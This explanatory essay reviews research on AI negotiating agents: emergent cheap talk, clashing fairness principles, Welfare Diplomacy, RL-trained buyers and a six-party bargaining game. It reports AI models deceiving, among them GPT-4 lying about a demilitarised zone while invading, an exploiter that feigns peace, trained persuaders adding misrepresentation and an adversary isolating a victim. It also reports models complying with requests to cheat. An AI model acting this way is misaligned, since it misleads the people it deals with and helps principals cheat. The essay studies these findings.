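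The agents could communicate in up to two ways. They could show each other their proposals, which were binding if accepted, and they could send strings of symbols that had no meaning at the start of training. Economists call these symbol messages cheap talk, because sending them does not reduce the sender's payoff or commit the sender to anything, and they cannot be verified. When the researchers hid the proposals, an agent had to decide whether to accept an offer it could not see.

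The table gives the agents' combined score as a fraction of the highest combined score possible.

| | Symbols only | Symbols and proposals | No communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish agents | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| Prosocial agents | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Selfish agents bargained sensibly when they could see binding proposals. They opened with ambitious demands, then made concessions, and each ended up with items worth more than half of the pile's total value to it. When they could exchange only symbols, they hardly negotiated. Most of their messages repeated a single symbol, and the two agents took turns taking all the items. Economic theory predicts this for selfish parties whose interests differ enough. If a message about an agent's values could change the outcome, the agent would send whichever message got it more items, so its partner has no reason to pay attention to the message.

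Prosocial agents did develop a code. The agent that moved second reported its values, and the agent that moved first used them to work out the best division. The researchers could predict the second agent's values from the messages with 81% accuracy, compared with 25% for selfish agents and about 20% for guessing.

Most of the prosocial agents' advantage came from the reward rather than from talking, since those that could not communicate still reached 0.95. An agent that earns the sum is rewarded equally for points scored by either side, so the pair can do well with a crude rule such as letting one agent take everything it values. Cao and colleagues suspect that the selfish agents failed partly because they had no memory of earlier games and could not punish a liar. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020), a survey, describes later work in which cheap talk also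 failed among self-interested agents, in games that resemble the prisoner's dilemma.

Prosocial agents did so well because their partners were prosocial too. In a further experiment, one agent trained against a community of ten, some selfish and some prosocial. When that agent was selfish and could see which partner it was facing, it got between 95% and 100% of the maximum possible against the prosocial ones. Giving a selfish partner all the items barely lowers a prosocial agent's shared score, as long as the partner values them, but it leaves the agent's principal with almost nothing.

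The same experiment suggests that a rival may be able to learn an agent's objective. Agents that could identify their partners learned a separate internal representation of each one, and these representations clustered by the partners' reward schemes. Observing how partners negotiated was enough to distinguish selfish partners from prosocial ones, at least over many games against the same ten partners.

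### Two fair-minded agents can still fail to agree

The prosocial agents also shared a definition of the common good, but two companies that train their agents separately may choose different definitions. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when they do. It represents each agent's idea of a good joint outcome as a welfare function, a rule that scores outcomes by how well they serve everyone. The sum of scores and the Nash product are both welfare functions.

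Their simplest example is a version of Bach or Stravinsky, a game in which two people want to go to the same concert but prefer different composers. The first number in each cell is the first agent's payoff.

| | Second agent picks Bach | Second agent picks Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First agent picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| First agent picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

An agent that maximises the sum picks Bach, because 4 + 1 = 5 is more than 2 + 2 = 4. An agent that maximises the worse-off party's payoff picks Stravinsky, where that party gets 2 instead of 1. An agent that maximises the Nash product would rather let a coin toss that both agents can see decide between the concerts. The expected payoffs are then 3 and 1.5, with a product of 4.5, while either concert alone gives a product of 4. All three principles are impartial, in the sense that swapping the parties' names would not change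 the choice. But if one agent follows the first principle and its partner follows the second, they go to different concerts and both get nothing.

The trouble arises because the payoffs are asymmetric. If they were (3, 2) and (2, 3), every impartial principle would lead to a fair coin toss. Impartiality also rules out some demands. No impartial principle supports choosing (1, 11) over (15, 10), so an agent that holds out for (1, 11) is being selfish. Many bargains fall between these two kinds of case, and in them both sides can defend what they ask for.

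Stastny and colleagues tested this with agents that learn two kinds of behaviour, one that maximises a chosen welfare function and one that punishes a partner that deviates from it. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins. Some coins gave a reward only if both agents collected them together, and the reward was larger for one agent than the other. Each agent could also collect certain coins alone. Taking only the shared coins maximised the sum of the two agents' rewards. An agent maximising a welfare function that penalises inequality would sometimes let the disadvantaged agent take a coin alone.

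On a scale where 1 is the best result under either principle and 0 is a complete failure to cooperate, two separately trained agents that both maximised the sum scored 0.82, and two trained to avoid inequality scored 0.95. A mixed pair scored 0.92 with the principles assigned one way round and 0.12 with them swapped. The agents sometimes mistook a partner's attempt at fairness for cheating and punished it. In mixed pairs, this clash probably occurs only when the disadvantaged player is the one trained to avoid inequality. If that player maximises the sum instead, it never takes the coins that would provoke its partner.

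An agent can avoid much of this by accepting more than one welfare function. Agents built to do this first check whether a partner is following a different function from an approved list. If so, they switch functions at random. They punish only behaviour that fits nothing on the list. Making one agent in the failing pair flexible in this way raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent was changed.

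However, a flexible agent that meets a stubborn one follows the stubborn one's principle. In the concert game, the first agent's principal does better under the sum and the second agent's principal does better under equality, so each principal has a selfish reason to insist on a principle that sounds fair. The principals again have to choose between tough and flexible delegates. Negotiation was also easier in the experiment than it usually is, because every agent knew its partner's payoffs.

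### Diplomacy without a winner

A principal can also keep a selfish objective and change what earns points. *Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) makes this change to the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players each run a European power. The players negotiate in private, then move armies and fleets to capture territories called supply centres. The first to hold 18 of the 34 centres wins. One player's victory is everyone else's defeat, so the standard game is zero-sum, like a bargain in which both agents maximise a relative score.

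In Welfare Diplomacy, a variant of Diplomacy, a player earns welfare points each year equal to the number of supply centres it holds minus the number of military units it has. The game lasts a fixed number of years and has no winner. Each player tries to collect as many points as possible. A player with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, but if it disbands three units it earns 3 points. Its neighbours can do the same without reducing its score. The risk is that a neighbour will keep its army and take the undefended centres.

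Mukobi and colleagues proved that peace can be stable in a simplified version with at least six players. Everyone claims one neutral centre and disbands in an agreed year. If anyone breaks the agreement, the others take that player's centres. All the players do better by disbanding in the first year than by waiting, but disbanding early leaves time for someone to rearm, so it works only if the others can organise a punishment.

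The researchers then had language models play both games, explaining the rules in the prompt instead of training the models on either score. Each model played all seven powers. Players stole far fewer supply centres from each other in Welfare Diplomacy than in standard Diplomacy. In Welfare Diplomacy, GPT-4 typically took neutral territory, proposed non-aggression pacts and started disbanding its units. In standard Diplomacy, it planned joint attacks on third parties and described its invasions as defensive. In one game, Austria assured Russia that it was leaving a border province as a demilitarised zone while moving into one of Russia's home territories.

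That is good evidence that the score matters, though five games per condition are too few to measure the effect precisely. The prompts differed as well as the rules, and a model told to collect "welfare points" may behave peacefully partly because of the word "welfare". Peaceful play was also not always productive. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 achieved higher joint welfare than players that moved at random, but many of the other models did only as well as random play or worse.

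The peaceful players were also easy to exploit. The researchers built an exploiter that behaved like an ordinary GPT-4 player until the others had disarmed or three years had passed. It then switched to a policy that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning to play standard Diplomacy, and conquered its neighbours. Near the end it went back to disbanding units and collecting points. A single exploiter among the seven players could profit from this strategy. When there were two, each did less well because they had to share the gains.

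The victims barely reacted. After Germany had seized an English home territory and built three new units, France, which had one unit left, wrote that it was glad their "peaceful coexistence continues". In another game, Turkey lost all its centres, and the model playing it reasoned that it had maximised its welfare points by disbanding. Austria disbanded its last unit despite noticing Germany's aggression, partly to stay competitive with France, which had more points. No rule rewarded having more points than France, so the model seems to have adopted a relative objective of its own.

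The models failed here as much through lack of skill as because of their objective. A player that seeks only its own welfare points has good reason to keep some defences and help punish an aggressor, so the models' goal suited peace, but they lacked the competence to protect it. The models also dated from 2023, and newer ones may be less easy to deceive.

### Language models trained to win

Language models that haven't been trained to negotiate often still bargain like the imitation model of 2017. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that models acting as buyers tend to put reaching a deal ahead of getting a good price. They give in within a few turns, reveal their price limits, or exceed their budget.

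The researchers trained a buyer with 30 billion parameters (a medium size by current standards) to haggle over products taken from Amazon listings. When the buyer closes a deal, its reward is

(B − P) / |B − C|

where B is the buyer's budget, P is the price and C is the seller's cost. If the budget is $50 and the cost is $30, a price of $35 earns 0.75 and a price of $50 earns 0. Ending without a deal also earns 0, and offering more than the budget earns −1. If the seller's cost is above the budget, the buyer does best to walk away. When a profitable deal is possible, the reward is the buyer's share of the joint surplus, so this is own-score training in the manner of 2017.

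At the start of training, the buyer made first offers close to its full budget. Within about 12 rounds of training, it had learned to open very low, and from round 12 to round 20 it opened so low that many negotiations ended in deadlock. Over the next 40 or so rounds, it kept opening low, learned to argue for those offers, and began closing deals again. By the end, it captured more of the surplus than models over ten times its size, including against stronger sellers and hostile ones that it had not met in training.

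A selfish reward still produces a harder bargainer, and still produces impasses during training. The buyer got past them, whereas the 2017 agents were still stubborn when they negotiated with people. One likely reason is that the simulated seller Liu and colleagues used could not go below its cost, so the buyer gained nothing by repeating an impossible demand. The 2017 agents also looked excellent until they negotiated with people, and a buyer trained this way might still annoy people, who walk away for reasons that a simulated seller may not have.

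Liu, Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets*, trained a seller on its own score to deal with several possible buyers. It learned comparable skills, opening with high prices and probing for the buyers willing to pay the most, and it earned substantially more than frontier models did.

These results limit what one can conclude from the failure of cheap talk in 2018. Those selfish agents had to invent a language and had no incentive to make it informative. A language model starts with English, which its partner already understands. Selfish training teaches it to use English persuasively but gives it no reason to be truthful. The buyer's reward contains no term for honesty, and in the sample message used to illustrate the format, a buyer with a $50 budget tells the seller that it "can only do $35".

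The clearest recent evidence on honesty comes from a different kind of contest. *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) trained models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts that an audience would prefer to a competing version. The reward was in effect relative, because a pitch succeeded only if it beat the other one. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people, played by GPT-4o-mini, chose between them. The model then trained on the version most of them preferred. In a second method, the model also learned to predict what the audience would think of each version.

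The experiments used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. With the second method, the trained Llama beat its untrained self in about 56% of sales contests, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although silicone did not appear in the product description. Real people shared the simulated audience's preference, choosing the trained Llama's text over the original in 520 of 925 comparisons, also about 56%.

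In nine of the ten combinations of model and harmful behaviour, the behaviour became more common after training, even though the prompts told the models to stay truthful. Disinformation in Qwen's social media posts nearly tripled with the second method, from 1.66% to 4.79%. The increase for Llama's sales pitches was smaller, at roughly one extra misrepresentation in every 300. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts instead fell, from 7.78% to 5.53%.

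Qwen's sales pitches are a poor example of the trade-off between competitive success and honesty that El and Zou say their results show. Misrepresentation rose from 0.91% to 1.43% with the first method, while the model's success rate barely changed. Its principal would have taken on more legal risk for almost no extra sales. The experiment also involved no bargaining, and recipients could not question a claim, make a counter-offer or remember a lie. It supports the 2017 finding that rewarding success can encourage deception nobody asked for, but it cannot be used to predict how much deception to expect in a negotiation.

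None of these newer experiments involved training agents on a shared score, so it remains unclear whether today's models would still clash over different ideas of fairness or let an aggressor take everything. The experiments suggest that hard bargainers have become easier to make. In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues first tried to create their exploiter by prompting a language model, which worked much less well than using a policy that other researchers had trained for conquest. By 2026, a price formula and a few dozen rounds of training were enough to turn a buyer that gave in easily into one that outbargained much larger models.

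## A six-party negotiation with greedy and adversarial agents

A principal who cannot retrain a language model can still change what it pursues by rewriting its instructions. Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* by changing the instructions of one, two or all of the agents in a six-party negotiation. With six parties, a greedy agent can persuade most of the group to agree at another party's expense, which it cannot do against a single opponent.

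### How a deal passes or fails

The game comes from a role-play exercise for teaching negotiation. A company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen. It negotiates with the ministry that would pay a grant, neighbouring cities that fear losing tourists, an environmental group called the Green Alliance, the city's governor and a workers' union. The six parties have to settle the size of the grant, whether to build onshore or offshore, how much to protect wildlife, how much Eventix pays the other cities, and how many jobs go to union members. Each issue has three to five options, which makes 720 possible deals.

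Each party has a secret score sheet on which its ideal deal is worth 100 points. Eventix cares most about the grant, while the Green Alliance gets all its points from location and wildlife. Each party also has a minimum score, called its reservation value, which it receives if there is no deal. A deal passes if at least five of the six parties reach their minimum, including Eventix and the ministry, so each of those two has a veto.

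The table applies the score sheets to three deals, all with a grant of £1.5 billion.

| | Minimum | Deal A | Deal B | Deal C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | | Mixed | Onshore | Onshore |
| Wildlife | | Enhanced | Enhanced | Enhanced |
| Payment to cities | | £100m | £200m | £200m |
| Union jobs to others | | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | No preference |
| Eventix | 55 | 57 | 44 | 56 |
| Ministry | 65 | 76 | 73 | 80 |
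| Cities | 31 | 35 | 56 | 48 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 77 | 100 | 100 |
| Governor | 30 | 63 | 52 | 34 |
| Union | 50 | 83 | 61 | 26 |
| Result | | Passes with six | Fails | Passes with five |

Deal B satisfies five parties and gives the Green Alliance everything it wants, but it leaves Eventix, which has a veto, 11 points below its minimum. Under the rules, Eventix would get a 10-point bonus if everyone else agreed, which would still leave it one point short. Deal C brings Eventix above its minimum by removing the union's hiring preference. This puts the union far below its minimum, but the union has no veto. Ignoring the bonus, only two of the 720 deals pass and give the Green Alliance 100 points, and both leave the union below its minimum.

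Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns, each speaking four times in random order. On its turn, an agent reads the last six public messages, reasons in a private scratchpad, and either supports an earlier deal or proposes a new one. It also writes a private plan for its next turn. At the end, Eventix makes a final proposal.

The agents never vote on that proposal. The researchers check it against the score sheets and count a party as agreeing if the proposal gives it at least its minimum score. A greedy Green Alliance therefore cannot block Deal A by refusing 77 points in the hope of 100. It can affect the result only by influencing what Eventix proposes.

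Deal A came from a game in which all the agents had cooperative instructions. The Eventix agent was considering a deal worth 58 points to it, with offshore building. It switched to a mixed location because the ministry wanted that, which lowered its score to 52, below its minimum. It then halved the payment to the cities, which raised its score to 57.

### Three sets of instructions

Abdelnabi and colleagues describe the agents' objectives with a single formula. Agent i looks for the deal that meets its own minimum and has the highest value of

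wᵢSᵢ + Σ wⱼSⱼ*

where Sᵢ is its own score, Sⱼ* is its guess at party j's score, and the weights w show how much it cares about each. A cooperative agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. A greedy agent gives its own score much more. An adversarial agent is greedy too, but it also puts a negative weight on one party's score and receives 150 points if there is no deal, more than any deal could bring it.

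The models received their objectives only in words. The researchers told cooperative agents that any deal above their minimum was better than none and that they were "very open to any compromise". They told greedy agents to get as high a score as possible while still reaching a deal. They told the adversary to sabotage the talks by isolating one party, backing deals that party would oppose and others might support. In the targeted version they named the union as the victim, and in the untargeted version the adversary chose the victim. No agent knew the others' instructions.

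The cooperative prompts describe a negotiator who adapts flexibly and finds common ground, and they advise the agent to win over the parties with vetoes. The greedy prompt for the Green Alliance contains neither passage, so the comparison combines a more selfish goal with less advice on how to reach agreement.

### What happened with GPT-4

When all six agents were cooperative and ran on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, 81% of games ended with a deal that passed, and 33% with one that satisfied everyone. The pass rate fell to 57% when the Green Alliance was greedy, and to 65% when the governor and the union both were. It fell much further, to 27%, when Eventix was greedy, because Eventix makes the final proposal.

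In the version presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2024, Abdelnabi and colleagues added games in which all six agents were greedy. The pass rate was 26%, almost the same as when only Eventix was greedy. For comparison, a simple program in which each party in turn changes one term at a time until it reaches its minimum passed 37% of the time, and GPT-4 agents told to propose deals at random passed 10%.

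The Green Alliance proposed deals that were better for itself when told to be greedy than when told to cooperate. Its proposals still gave the six parties a fairly high average score, since it wanted a deal. In one game, the others converged on a deal that gave it the highest possible score. In another, Eventix accepted both of the Green Alliance's demands, then raised the grant to £2 billion and cut the payment to the cities to bring its own score back to exactly 55 points. By the score sheets, that left the ministry with 54 points when it needed 65, so the deal failed.

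Greed may still have been a good choice for the Green Alliance's principal. Suppose the Alliance gets 50 points whenever the talks fail. If it gets 77 points in 81% of games by cooperating and 100 points in 57% by being greedy, it averages about 72 points with cooperation and 78.5 with greed. These scores are only illustrative, since the real ones varied from game to game, but a principal might choose instructions that make deals less frequent if they raise its average score.

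The adversary lowered the pass rate to 63% when it chose its victim and to 58% when the researchers named one. Part of the drop may come from a stricter test, because all five other parties had to get their minimum in these games, whereas a cooperative game could leave out any party that had no veto.

An untargeted adversary playing the Green Alliance noticed that the other five parties had agreed on a deal and judged that the union would be the easiest to split off. It proposed its own ideal terms, with no union hiring preference, and planned to play down the harm to the union. The attempt was clumsy because the proposal would also have left the ministry and the cities below their minimum scores. The other agents often recognised such proposals as outliers and stayed with the majority.

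In one game, the targeted adversary took a subtler approach, proposing a mixed location, enhanced wildlife protection, a middling grant, a moderate payment to the cities and no union preference. This deal meets every party's minimum except the union's, which it misses by 4 points with a score of 46. It gives Eventix 64 and the ministry 86, both more than in Deal A, so both veto holders had reason to support it. The adversary also planned to hint that the union was being unreasonable. In the targeted games, Eventix's proposals gave the union a lower score on average.

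Carrying out such a plan takes some skill. When the weaker GPT-3.5 played the adversary, its proposals did not raise its own score or lower the victim's as instructed.

### The same instructions with other models

Carrasco Pollo, Kapetangeorgis and colleagues (2026), in *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games*, repeated the experiments with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and Qwen2.5-72B, an open model from Alibaba, with 20 games per condition. The table gives the percentage of games that ended with a deal acceptable to at least five parties, alongside the original GPT-4 results.

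| Instructions | GPT-4 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cooperative | 81 | 55 | 85 |
| Green Alliance greedy | 57 | 80 | 95 |
| Eventix greedy | 27 | 45 | 50 |
| Governor and union greedy | 65 | 95 | 75 |
| All greedy | 26 | 50 | 15 |
| Adversary, own choice of victim | 63 | 90 | 85 |
| Adversary, named victim | 58 | 70 | 85 |

A greedy Eventix reduced agreement with every model, although GPT-4o mini reached only two fewer deals in 20 games. When every party was greedy, Qwen's agreement rate fell drastically, but GPT-4o mini reached only one fewer deal. The adversary did not change Qwen's rate, and GPT-4o mini reached more deals with an adversary than without one.

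Carrasco Pollo and colleagues report confirming the original claim that greedy and adversarial instructions harm the group. Their agreement results only partly support this. In twelve comparisons of games with altered instructions against the cooperative games, agreement fell in five, rose in five and did not change in two.

The effects on individual scores replicated better. The Green Alliance again scored higher when greedy, and the union again scored lower when it was the named victim. In the last round, the greedy Green Alliance was about 13 points above the group's average with GPT-4o mini and about 25 above with Qwen. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues infer that stronger models follow such instructions more faithfully. This is plausible, but two models are weak evidence for a trend.

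The untargeted games are also an imperfect comparison for the targeted ones. With GPT-4o mini, the union finished about 34 points below the group's average even when nobody had named it as the target. The adversary may have targeted the union anyway, as the GPT-4 adversary did in the game described above.

The percentages for GPT-4 may be too high. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues found that the original evaluation script lowered Eventix's minimum by 10 points in every game, although the rules offered those points only for a unanimous deal. The script also used Eventix's last valid deal if its final message didn't contain one. The first error matters particularly for the greedy games, because a deal that pushed Eventix down to 49 points at the Green Alliance's insistence would have counted as a success. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues corrected both errors in their own runs and do not think the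 errors invalidate the original results.

### Can one greedy party help the others agree?

Surprisingly, a greedy Green Alliance raised the agreement rate from 55% to 80% with GPT-4o mini and from 85% to 95% with Qwen. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues suggest that the other agents respond to a single greedy party by conceding earlier or building broader coalitions. This could happen in principle, as when a flexible delegate concedes to a tough one.

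They did not test this explanation, however, and parts of it fit the data poorly. Broader coalitions should have made deals that satisfied all six parties more common, but the share of such deals rose only from 5% to 10% with GPT-4o mini, a difference of one game, and stayed at zero with Qwen. Agreement with GPT-4o mini also rose when the Green Alliance was trying to sabotage the talks, so greed may not be the cause.

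The greedy agent may instead have been easier to understand. In the GPT-4 games, Abdelnabi and colleagues noticed that greedy agents stated their top priorities more clearly. In one message, the Green Alliance asked for enhanced wildlife protection and offered to support the others on the grant, the payment to the cities and the hiring rules. An Eventix agent trying to trade across issues can use that information, and it learns much less from a cooperative agent that accepts whatever is proposed. If this explanation is right, a cooperative Green Alliance told to state its priorities plainly should produce the same improvement.

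The increases may also be due to chance. With Qwen, the increase is from 17 games to 19. With GPT-4o mini, it is from 11 to 16, and by a standard exact test, a gap at least that large would occur almost one time in five if the instructions made no difference. The larger increases for GPT-4o mini, to 18 and 19 games, are harder to attribute to chance, but the proposed explanation does not cover them, because they come from the untargeted adversary and from the greedy governor and union.

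Generalising from this one game is also risky. Carrasco Pollo and colleagues tried cooperative agents in the other games from the original study and found that the ranking of models changed from game to game. Mistral-Small, for example, reached agreement in 80% of the sports-zone games but in none of the games in another scenario. Two reasoning models from DeepSeek came close to solving the sports-zone game, reaching agreement in at least 90% of cooperative games, but Carrasco Pollo and colleagues did not give them greedy or adversarial instructions.

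### Selfish agents or unskilled ones?

All the agents so far had instructions to be cooperative, greedy or adversarial. In *Explicit Cooperation Shapes Human-Like Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation*, Jiang and Akçakır (2025) compared language models that were explicitly told to cooperate with ones that were not. The models role-played negotiations in which the parties had a fallback if the talks failed. The researchers also tried to encourage cooperation indirectly, by giving agents personality traits such as agreeableness.

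Without the instruction, agents succeeded 50–80% less often. They also did 50–60% worse than people had done in earlier studies. Agreeableness helped only slightly, and the other traits had no consistent effect.

Selfishness alone is a poor explanation for failing to reach a deal. In the sports-zone game, a perfectly selfish Eventix that knew everyone's scores would propose a £2 billion grant, a mixed location, basic wildlife protection, £200 million for the cities and no union preference. This deal gives Eventix 77 points, the most it can get from any deal that passes, and gives the ministry exactly its minimum of 65. Only the Green Alliance falls short, with 47. Such an agent would reach agreement every time. The greedy Eventix agents mostly failed because they did not know how far they could push the others, or could not work it out.

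Other results from the GPT-4 study also suggest that the agents' skill matters. Abdelnabi and colleagues varied how the agents reasoned in private while keeping their cooperative goal the same, and the pass rate ranged from 15% to 81%. The agents did best when they thought about what the others wanted, chose a deal and planned their next move. They did worst when they also had to calculate their score for every earlier deal and list three candidates. The extra steps led them to favour deals that scored well for themselves. As a result, the cooperative agents behaved much like greedy ones and reached fewer deals than the agents in the greedy Eventix games.

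Replacing an agent with a weaker model can do about as much harm as making it greedy. When GPT-3.5 played the governor and the union under cooperative instructions, the pass rate was 62%, compared with 65% when GPT-4 played them greedily. In games played entirely by GPT-3.5, the agents proposed deals below their own minimums 19% of the time, which a selfish agent would not do on purpose.

An instruction to cooperate can help with both problems, because it makes an agent care more about the others' results and can also direct it to think about what they need, as the cooperative prompts in the sports-zone game did. Jiang and Akçakır's comparison doesn't separate these effects. The weak influence of agreeableness is some evidence against selfishness as the main problem, since a more agreeable agent should at least be willing to concede. But Jiang and Akçakır suggest that personality is too subtle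 a cue, in which case the trait may not have changed the agents' aims much.

The comparison with people is also hard to interpret. The human results come from earlier studies, whose participants may have had different incentives. People also tend to compromise in a role-play without being told to.

The proposals in failed games would be better evidence of whether an agent is selfish or unskilled. A skilled but selfish agent should propose deals on or near the Pareto frontier that favour its own side, and should fail by demanding slightly too much. An unskilled agent should also propose deals that are bad for everyone, including its own principal. An agent that demands too much needs a different objective or a better estimate of what the others will accept, but an agent that misreads its own score sheet will bargain badly whatever objective its principal gives it.

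## Instructions people write for their agents, and whether harshness pays

In the six-party game, researchers wrote the agents' instructions to compare cooperation, greed and sabotage. In ordinary use, the principal writes them, based on what they are comfortable having done in their name and what they think works. A single tough negotiation can change what people are comfortable with, and many seem to be wrong about what works.

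### Would people let an agent lie for them?

Mell, Lucas and colleagues (2020), in *The Effects of Experience on Deception in Human-Agent Negotiation*, asked 741 people to imagine negotiating for something important to them, such as a house or a car. Some imagined bargaining for themselves, and others imagined programming an agent to do it. Everyone then rated 17 tactics from 1 (would never authorise) to 7 (certainly would). Ten of the tactics make up a deception score, covering misrepresentation (such as exaggerating one's alternatives), withholding information, and displays of anger or disappointment meant to win concessions.

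People programming an agent averaged 4.17 on willingness to deceive, compared with 3.86 for people bargaining for themselves. The gap is about a quarter of a standard deviation and comes mostly from inexperienced negotiators. People who considered themselves experienced were about as willing to deceive in person as through an agent.

"Deception" is a loose label for some of these tactics, such as hiding your bottom line from your opponent, which is standard advice and involves no lie. Most people were comfortable with an agent that withholds information (an average of 5.09 across both groups) but lukewarm about one that misrepresents it (3.69, below the midpoint of the scale).

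Their views also depend on recent experience. In *Welcome to the Real World*, Mell, Lucas and Gratch (2018) had people fill in the same list before and after a ten-minute negotiation with an agent over 20 items. The agents followed scripts and never lied. Tough agents opened by demanding nearly everything and conceded slowly, while fair ones proposed even splits throughout. Each kind came in a polite and a rude version. If a person complained "Your offer sucks!", the polite fair agent apologised and asked what mattered to them, and the rude one answered "Well, so does your face!"

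After facing a tough agent, people became more willing to have their own agent misrepresent things, and their average willingness rose from 3.63 to 4.09. After a fair agent, it fell from 3.96 to 3.84. Rudeness had no significant effect. Mell and colleagues think people answer hard bargaining in kind. The change remained after they adjusted for how many points each person had won, so it was not just resentment at losing.

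The effect may be smaller than it looks. The people who met tough agents happened to start out less willing to deceive, so part of their increase could be a drift back towards the average. The final ratings alone differ by 0.25. The 2020 article reports the same result in the last of its three studies, but this is probably not a replication, because the design is the same and the reliability statistics for all five groups of tactics match to two decimal places.

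### Why programming an agent can make people fairer

De Melo, Marsella and Gratch had reached a more optimistic conclusion in *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented by Autonomous Agents*, also from 2018. In their experiments, people who acted through an agent offered the other side more than people who acted directly. This held in the ultimatum game, where rejecting an offer leaves both sides with nothing, and in the impunity game, where it leaves only the responder with nothing. Because proposers in the impunity game keep their share even if the offer is rejected, fear of rejection cannot explain all of the extra generosity.

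Their explanation was that programming an agent makes people decide in advance, which leads them to think more about the other side and about what is fair. One of their experiments supports this, because people who were asked to state their decisions ahead of time, with no agent involved, also became fairer.

That result also helps reconcile the two sets of findings. In the 2020 study by Mell and colleagues, everyone decided in advance, including the people who imagined bargaining for themselves. If planning makes people fair, it would have done so in both groups, and the comparison would show only the added effect of using an agent. That effect could be a sense of distance from the lie, which would make deception easier.

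The studies also measured different things. De Melo and colleagues looked at how people shared money, and a person can offer a fair split while hiding their bottom line. In the 2020 comparison, people said which tactics they would authorise in a hypothetical deal, and some may have overstated how tough they would be because nothing was at stake.

### Vague goals and dishonest delegation

People may behave worse when they don't have to spell out what they want. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour*, published in Nature in 2025. Participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. When people reported the rolls themselves, about 95% were honest.

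Other participants delegated the reporting to a machine. Some wrote explicit rules for what it should report for each roll, and about three-quarters of them stayed honest. Others only set a goal, somewhere between maximising accuracy and maximising profit, and between 12% and 16% of them stayed honest. Both groups could get the machine to cheat, but those who set a goal could do it by choosing profit, without having to write a rule that a roll of two should be reported as a six.

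This fits the finding of de Melo and colleagues fairly well, since their participants had to say exactly how much their agent would offer. It also suggests that explicitness may matter more than whether a machine is involved. The result may not carry over to bargaining, though, because the die-roll task had no opposing party and the money came from the experimenters. Some people who would overcharge a research budget might be more careful with a supplier they expect to meet again.

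If the finding does carry over, the usual way of instructing a language model is the risky one. "Get me the best price you can" sets a goal but leaves the method open, so the principal never has to ask for a lie. Köbis and colleagues also found that when people asked outright for cheating, human agents often refused, while language models mostly complied. Instructions that prohibited the particular kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance with these requests but usually did not eliminate it.

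### A tournament of 180,000 negotiations

The prompt-writing competition that Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT ran in February 2025 offers far more data on which instructions work than any other study. It had 278 entrants, from over 40 countries according to MIT Sloan, and about three in ten had considerable or extensive negotiating experience.

Entrants practised by having agents haggle over a used lamp. In a preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated the price of a used table. The entrants then saw how their agents had done and revised their prompts, and 197 agents went on to the final round. The final round covered three scenarios: the price of a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. The contracts covered several issues, which left room for log-rolling (trading concessions on one issue for gains on another).

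In each scenario, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role, so no agent could get a better average by drawing easier opponents. This produced 64,262 negotiations in the preliminary round and 115,836 in the final, or 180,098 in all.

In the price negotiations, an agent scored the difference between the agreed price and the price available elsewhere, and an impasse was worth nothing. In the contract negotiations, an agent could earn up to 3,500 points, and an impasse gave each side 500. Agents failed to reach a deal surprisingly often. About 75% of the table negotiations ended in a deal, as did 63% of the rental negotiations. In the table round, individual agents' deal rates ranged from 9% to 96%.

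The judges ranked agents on the value they claimed, the value both sides created, the impression they left on the counterpart, and how few messages they needed. Entrants who only wanted a prize therefore had some reason to make their agents pleasant, but a company that cares only about price would not reward an agent for the counterpart's good opinion.

The researchers had GPT-4.5 rate each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth and for dominance. Warmth meant friendliness, empathy and a nonjudgmental understanding of the other side's needs. Dominance meant being firm or forceful and pressing one's own interests. As a check, one researcher also rated a random fifth of the prompts. Agreement with GPT-4.5 was good, at 0.78 for warmth and 0.76 for dominance, where 1 would be perfect.

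A prompt can rate high for warmth without giving the agent a generous goal. The prompt for an agent called "Mr. Nice Guy" scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. The agent was to give constant thanks and "sincerely act as though you're not thinking of your own gain". When buying a table, it was to suggest finding the seller ten student customers by the next day, and then offer $0.

Mr. Nice Guy was less cunning in practice. In one negotiation, it offered a chair for $100, and the buyer objected that a local store had a similar one for $120. Although this comparison supported the $100 price, Mr. Nice Guy came down to $80 as a gesture of goodwill.

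### Warm agents closed more deals on slightly worse terms

Vaccaro and colleagues estimated how an agent's results varied with the warmth and dominance of its prompt. The table converts their estimates into the difference in results associated with 50 extra points on each scale. "No clear link" means the estimate was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Scenario | Warmth, all negotiations | Warmth, closed deals only | Dominance, all negotiations | Dominance, closed deals only |
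|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | +$6 | −$6 | No clear link | No clear link |
| Chair | +$3 | No clear link | +$3 | +$4 |
| Employment | +112 points | −33 points | No clear link | +28 points |
| Rental | +226 points | −90 points | No clear link | No clear link |

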